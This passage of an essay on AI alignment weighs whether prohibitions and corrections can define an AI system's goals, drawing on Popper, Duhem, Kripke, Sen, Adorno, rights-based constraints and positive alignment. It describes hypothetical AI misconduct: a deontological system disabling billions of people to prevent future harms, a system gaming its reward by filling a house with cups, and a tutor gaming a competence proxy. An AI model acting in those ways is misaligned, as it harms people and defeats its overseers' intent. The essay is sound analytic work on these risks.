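Cheng accepts that prohibitions may not capture helpfulness, creativity or tone, and so proposes using constraints for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and preferences for the rest. This is much more modest than replacing preferences, and the objections above weaken it less.

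### What a counterexample refutes

Cheng bases the asymmetry on the work of the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who pointed out that a single black swan refutes "all swans are white", while no number of white swans can prove it. Cheng infers that knowing what is wrong has a privileged status over knowing what is right.

But Popper's asymmetry depends on the form of the claim under test. A single "no" refutes the claim that every place in this kitchen is allowed, just as a single "yes" refutes the claim that every place is forbidden. So a verdict of either "right" or "wrong" on a single output can refute a general claim.

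Refuting a theory also doesn't show which of its rivals is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. She can't have bought six oranges, but she could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, made the same point about light. Showing that it isn't a stream of particles wouldn't prove that it is a wave, because it might be something nobody has thought of. In geometry, refuting one of two contradictory theorems does prove the other. Elimination also works in the kitchen with eight places, because the list of candidates is complete, but most goals have no such list.

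Curves through data points show how large the remaining set can be. The rule y = 2x fits the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). So does

y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at all three points. At x = 4, the first rule gives 8 and the others give 8 + 6c, which can be any number at all. A fourth point would settle c and eliminate infinitely many curves, but infinitely many more complicated ones would still fit. The encyclopedia cautions that scientists rarely choose theories by fitting curves, so the example alone doesn't prove that science has this problem.

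Duhem raised a second difficulty, which W. V. O. Quine later extended to all knowledge. A theory predicts something only together with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments. When the prediction fails, at least one of these is false, either the theory or an assumption, but the failure doesn't show which. In the 19th century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and this led them to Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but this time the fault lay in Newton's theory.

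The robot faces this choice whenever it hears "no". Suppose it is 90% sure that the cup belongs on the drying rack. If it is wrong, the owner will certainly object. If it is right, there is still a 20% chance that it will hear a "no", because she often scolds her dog. After one "no", the probability that the rack is right is

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.64,

so the robot should still favour the rack. A second "no" on another occasion lowers the figure to 0.26. The robot can reach a sensible conclusion, but only because it has an estimate of how often the owner talks to the dog.

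The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that people draw exaggerated conclusions from Duhem and Quine. He argued that ordinary principles of good reasoning rule out most attempts to save a theory by blaming something else, even if it is logically possible to save any theory that way. The encyclopedia replies on Quine's behalf that these principles belong to the same web of beliefs and are open to revision too. Laudan's argument is still useful for a robot, because a reasonable prior can make some explanations of a "no" far more likely than others, though the prior has to come from somewhere other than the "no".

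### Rules that fit every correction

Scientists at least assume that there is a fact their evidence bears on. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presented an argument for doubting this assumption about rules and meanings. He found the argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and did not endorse it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains the argument using the example of a person who has never added numbers larger than 57. When asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5. Every sum she has done and every correction a teacher has given her fits both rules.

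Unlike the curve problem, this one remains even when no evidence is missing. The sceptic allows her perfect access to every fact about her past behaviour and her mind, and still asks which of these facts made her mean addition. She might say that she was following a general instruction, such as counting two heaps together, but the sceptic will answer that "counting" could have a deviant meaning too. If no fact settles what she meant, then no fact settles what an owner means by "never put a cup near heat" in a situation the owner has never considered.

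Some philosophers reply that she means addition because she is disposed to give the sum when asked, a view known as *dispositionalism*. One problem, apart from the question of what she ought to answer, is that her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too large for any human brain to handle. Simon Blackburn compares her to a glass, which we call fragile even in places it will never reach, such as Alpha Centauri. Paul Boghossian answers that a glass could break there without becoming a different kind of thing, but a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe.

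The other problem is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means by "+", then 28 is correct for the operation he means, and he never makes a mistake. The same problem affects a robot that defines its owner's goal as whatever she is disposed to leave unpunished. Under that definition she can't object by mistake, so the robot would have no reason to look for the errors and biases behind her feedback.

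Non-reductionists hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state, which can't be explained in other terms. Kripke considers this answer and rejects it. The solution he attributes to Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact that determines what Jones means and looks at the community instead. People say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with theirs often enough, and this is useful when they want to buy five apples from him. Critics object that "agreeing often enough" is itself a rule, so the sceptic can ask what fixes its meaning. George Wilson takes a middle position: there are facts about meaning, but people settle them over time through use, not in advance. His critics doubt that this answers the sceptic either.

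A designer can build a learner without settling this dispute. People generally continue a series of sums in the same way, and a robot with similar habits would usually apply their rules to new cases as they do. But it would do so because it shared their habits, which it could not have acquired from the corrections alone.

### Knowing wrongs without a theory of the good

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that we can identify manifest injustices, such as a preventable famine, without a theory of the perfectly just society. He also argued that such a theory wouldn't help much, just as knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world doesn't help us compare the heights of two others.

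Sen's argument supports comparisons more than flags. He wants to decide which of two feasible arrangements is less unjust, which requires ranking them. The philosopher A. John Simmons objected that comparing two smaller peaks can mislead someone who wants to reach the highest one, since the higher of the two may not be on the way there. A series of improvements, each removing an injustice, could lead to an arrangement from which further progress is difficult. Sen could answer that people dying in a famine can't wait for a complete theory of justice.

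Theodor Adorno, a German philosopher who wrote in the aftermath of Auschwitz, took the more radical view that people in modern society couldn't know what a good life would be, but knew enough about the bad to resist it. Fabian Freyenhagen defended this position in *Adorno's Practical Philosophy* (2013), arguing that the badness of suffering gives people reasons to act even without an account of the good. A common objection, associated with Jürgen Habermas, is that critics of society must be able to justify the standards they use. Freyenhagen doubts that every judgement needs such a justification; someone who demands a theory before condemning a death camp seems to have misunderstood what is wrong with it.

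This is a strong defence of the claim that people can know what is wrong before they know what is right. It gives much less support to the claim that the wrongs determine what is right, and Adorno didn't think they did. Its guidance is mostly about what to resist and what to refrain from doing.

### Constraints around a separate goal

If people agree more easily on what is wrong, but this doesn't determine a goal, designers can specify the goal and the wrongs separately. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that an AI system should get its goal from its owner and its limits from negative human rights. A negative right, such as the right to life, protects people from interference, while a positive right entitles them to something, such as schooling. They leave out positive rights because requiring every AI system to provide pensions makes no sense.

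They choose rights over general human values mainly because agreement on rights is more likely. Countries can accept the same list, including protections for life and property, for different religious, ethical or political reasons. To make the list precise, they define a violation as whatever a designated court or similar body would judge to be one. A system would learn to predict these judgements from sources such as case law, including more than 60,000 judgements of the European Court of Human Rights. It would then drop any plan that was too risky.

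A total ban on risk would paralyse the system, since almost any action could conceivably harm someone. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore block plans above a very low threshold of risk and subtract an expected penalty from the rest. Suppose the most that the system can earn from its task is R, and p is the highest probability of a violation that people will tolerate. A penalty of

R / p

then makes any riskier plan worth less than doing nothing. (They describe p as the probability of respecting the right, but the formula works only if p is the tolerated risk.) With p at 0.1%, the penalty is 1,000 times the largest possible reward.

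This works only if the reward has an upper limit. Otherwise, a large enough reward will outweigh any fixed penalty. The threshold also applies to one plan at a time. A system that carried out 1,000 independent plans, each with a 0.1% risk of a violation, would have a 63% chance of at least one, so designers would have to limit the total risk as well.

Bajgar and Horenovsky call their proposal a partial contribution that may need to be combined with suitable positive goals. If the owner specifies a goal badly, the system will pursue the nearest unblocked strategy that violates nobody's rights. For example, if the owner rewarded it for the number of cups on the shelves, it might fill the house with cups.

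### Duties that recommend doing nothing

*Deontology*, the family of moral theories built on duties, also limits how agents may pursue their goals. D'Alessandro argues that it is a less safe source of constraints for AI than it seems, even if engineers could instil it perfectly.

Absolute prohibitions raise the problem of risk again. Forbidding only acts above a threshold of risk avoids paralysis, but it gives the system no basis for choosing between two forbidden acts. The system might then be indifferent between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction. D'Alessandro notes that no theory of how to combine absolute prohibitions with risk is widely accepted.

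Many deontologists prefer a moderate version, in which harms count for more than benefits of the same size. It might forbid killing one person to save one other but allow killing one to save a million. The same weighting can also count against creating new people. Suppose a typical life contains 70 units of good and 30 of bad, and harms count three times as much as benefits. Creating such a life then scores 70 − 3 × 30 = −20, so a system that followed this rule would treat having children as wrong, even though the person created may be glad to be alive.

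Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill extended this reasoning to almost everything people do. Even a short car trip can change the traffic, which can change when a couple conceives a child. A different child is then born, and the driver has partly caused all the pains and pleasures in the lives of that child and its descendants. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, and the benefits don't vastly outweigh the harms, the driver should have stayed at home. Mogensen and MacAskill meant to challenge deontologists, not to recommend inaction. D'Alessandro favours Charlotte Unruh's reply that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the behaviour doesn't increase anyone's prior risk of suffering harm.

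A system that did nothing would be useless but harmless, but D'Alessandro worries that some versions of deontology would lead it to act. Many deontologists hold that each agent must avoid doing wrong itself, even to prevent wrongs by others, which would forbid killing people to stop them from having children. Some also hold, however, that an agent may violate a few rights now to prevent itself from violating many more later. If a system with this view expected people to use it to create 10²³ new beings, it might decide to disable the 10¹⁰ or so people who could make it do so.

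These scenarios assume a powerful system that follows a principle to its conclusion without the doubts that would stop most people. D'Alessandro doesn't claim that all moral rules are dangerous, and supports further research on some forms of deontology. But the examples show that following a principle about avoiding harm can lead to a future that almost nobody wants, even among people who accept the principle. They reject it because they value things it would lack.

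### The case for positive alignment

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research has concentrated too much on preventing harm, an approach it calls *negative alignment*. The paper, whose contributors include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes adding a second programme to build systems that remain safe but also actively support human flourishing.

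AI safety has been compared with psychology, which spent much of the 20th century on depression, anxiety and other disorders. That work was necessary, but a questionnaire that detects depression doesn't measure whether someone has a good life. Psychologists had to develop separate measures of meaning, strengths and relationships. Similarly, a model can pass every safety test and still be mediocre, sycophantic or unhelpful.

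Laukkonen and colleagues picture a system's possible behaviour as a landscape. Harmful behaviour lies in basins that the system can slide into, and rules act as hills that push it away. The rules leave a large region of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe", and nothing draws the system to any particular part of it. Similarly, the pole-balancer's training gave it no incentive to hold the pole still. Positive alignment would add basins of good behaviour for the system to settle into.

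They also think that lists of harms will become unmanageable as systems act more independently, because nobody can anticipate every situation. A system with a positive aim might do better where no rule applies. Cheng holds almost the opposite view, that there are finitely many wrongs but endless preferences. Neither paper reports an experiment that would decide between these views. The landscape is so far a metaphor. A system drawn towards a poorly chosen ideal could also do harm that a simple rule would have prevented.

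Laukkonen and colleagues give harm prevention considerable credit, reporting that recent language models refuse over 97% of dangerous requests, while early ones refused almost none. They also accept that people can agree more easily on what a model shouldn't do than on what flourishing is. But they point out that safety rules contain value judgements too. A model might refuse to help build a bomb yet agree to make a factory farm more efficient, even though some people consider factory farming a serious wrong.

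A positive target has to specify more, and philosophers disagree about what it should contain. The paper groups theories of a good life into four families, which emphasise happiness, the satisfaction of desires, a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge, or the exercise of human virtues. These can diverge, for example when a tutoring chatbot does a student's homework perfectly. It satisfies her immediate wish and may make her happier that evening, but she learns nothing, even though the chatbot has stated no falsehoods and revealed no secrets.

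For such cases, Laukkonen and colleagues want to measure whether a system helps people complete a task while they build the skill to do it alone. This means following people for months, which takes far more effort than checking single answers. They suggest that changes in a user's sense of autonomy and competence might serve as an early indicator. This indicator could fail as other proxies do, because a chatbot might learn to make students feel competent without teaching them anything.

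The most serious worry is paternalism, because a system that promotes flourishing could push its users towards its developers' idea of a good life. Laukkonen and colleagues respond that users should choose the target themselves, and they distinguish guidance that users consent to from guidance that experts impose. One student could ask for a tutor that withholds answers until she has tried, and another could ask for one that simply follows instructions.

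A student's earlier request also helps the tutor interpret a "no". If the first student says "no" when the tutor withholds an answer at midnight, the tutor can weigh her objection against what she asked for at the start of term. Without that request, it could not tell whether she was rejecting the method or was just tired.
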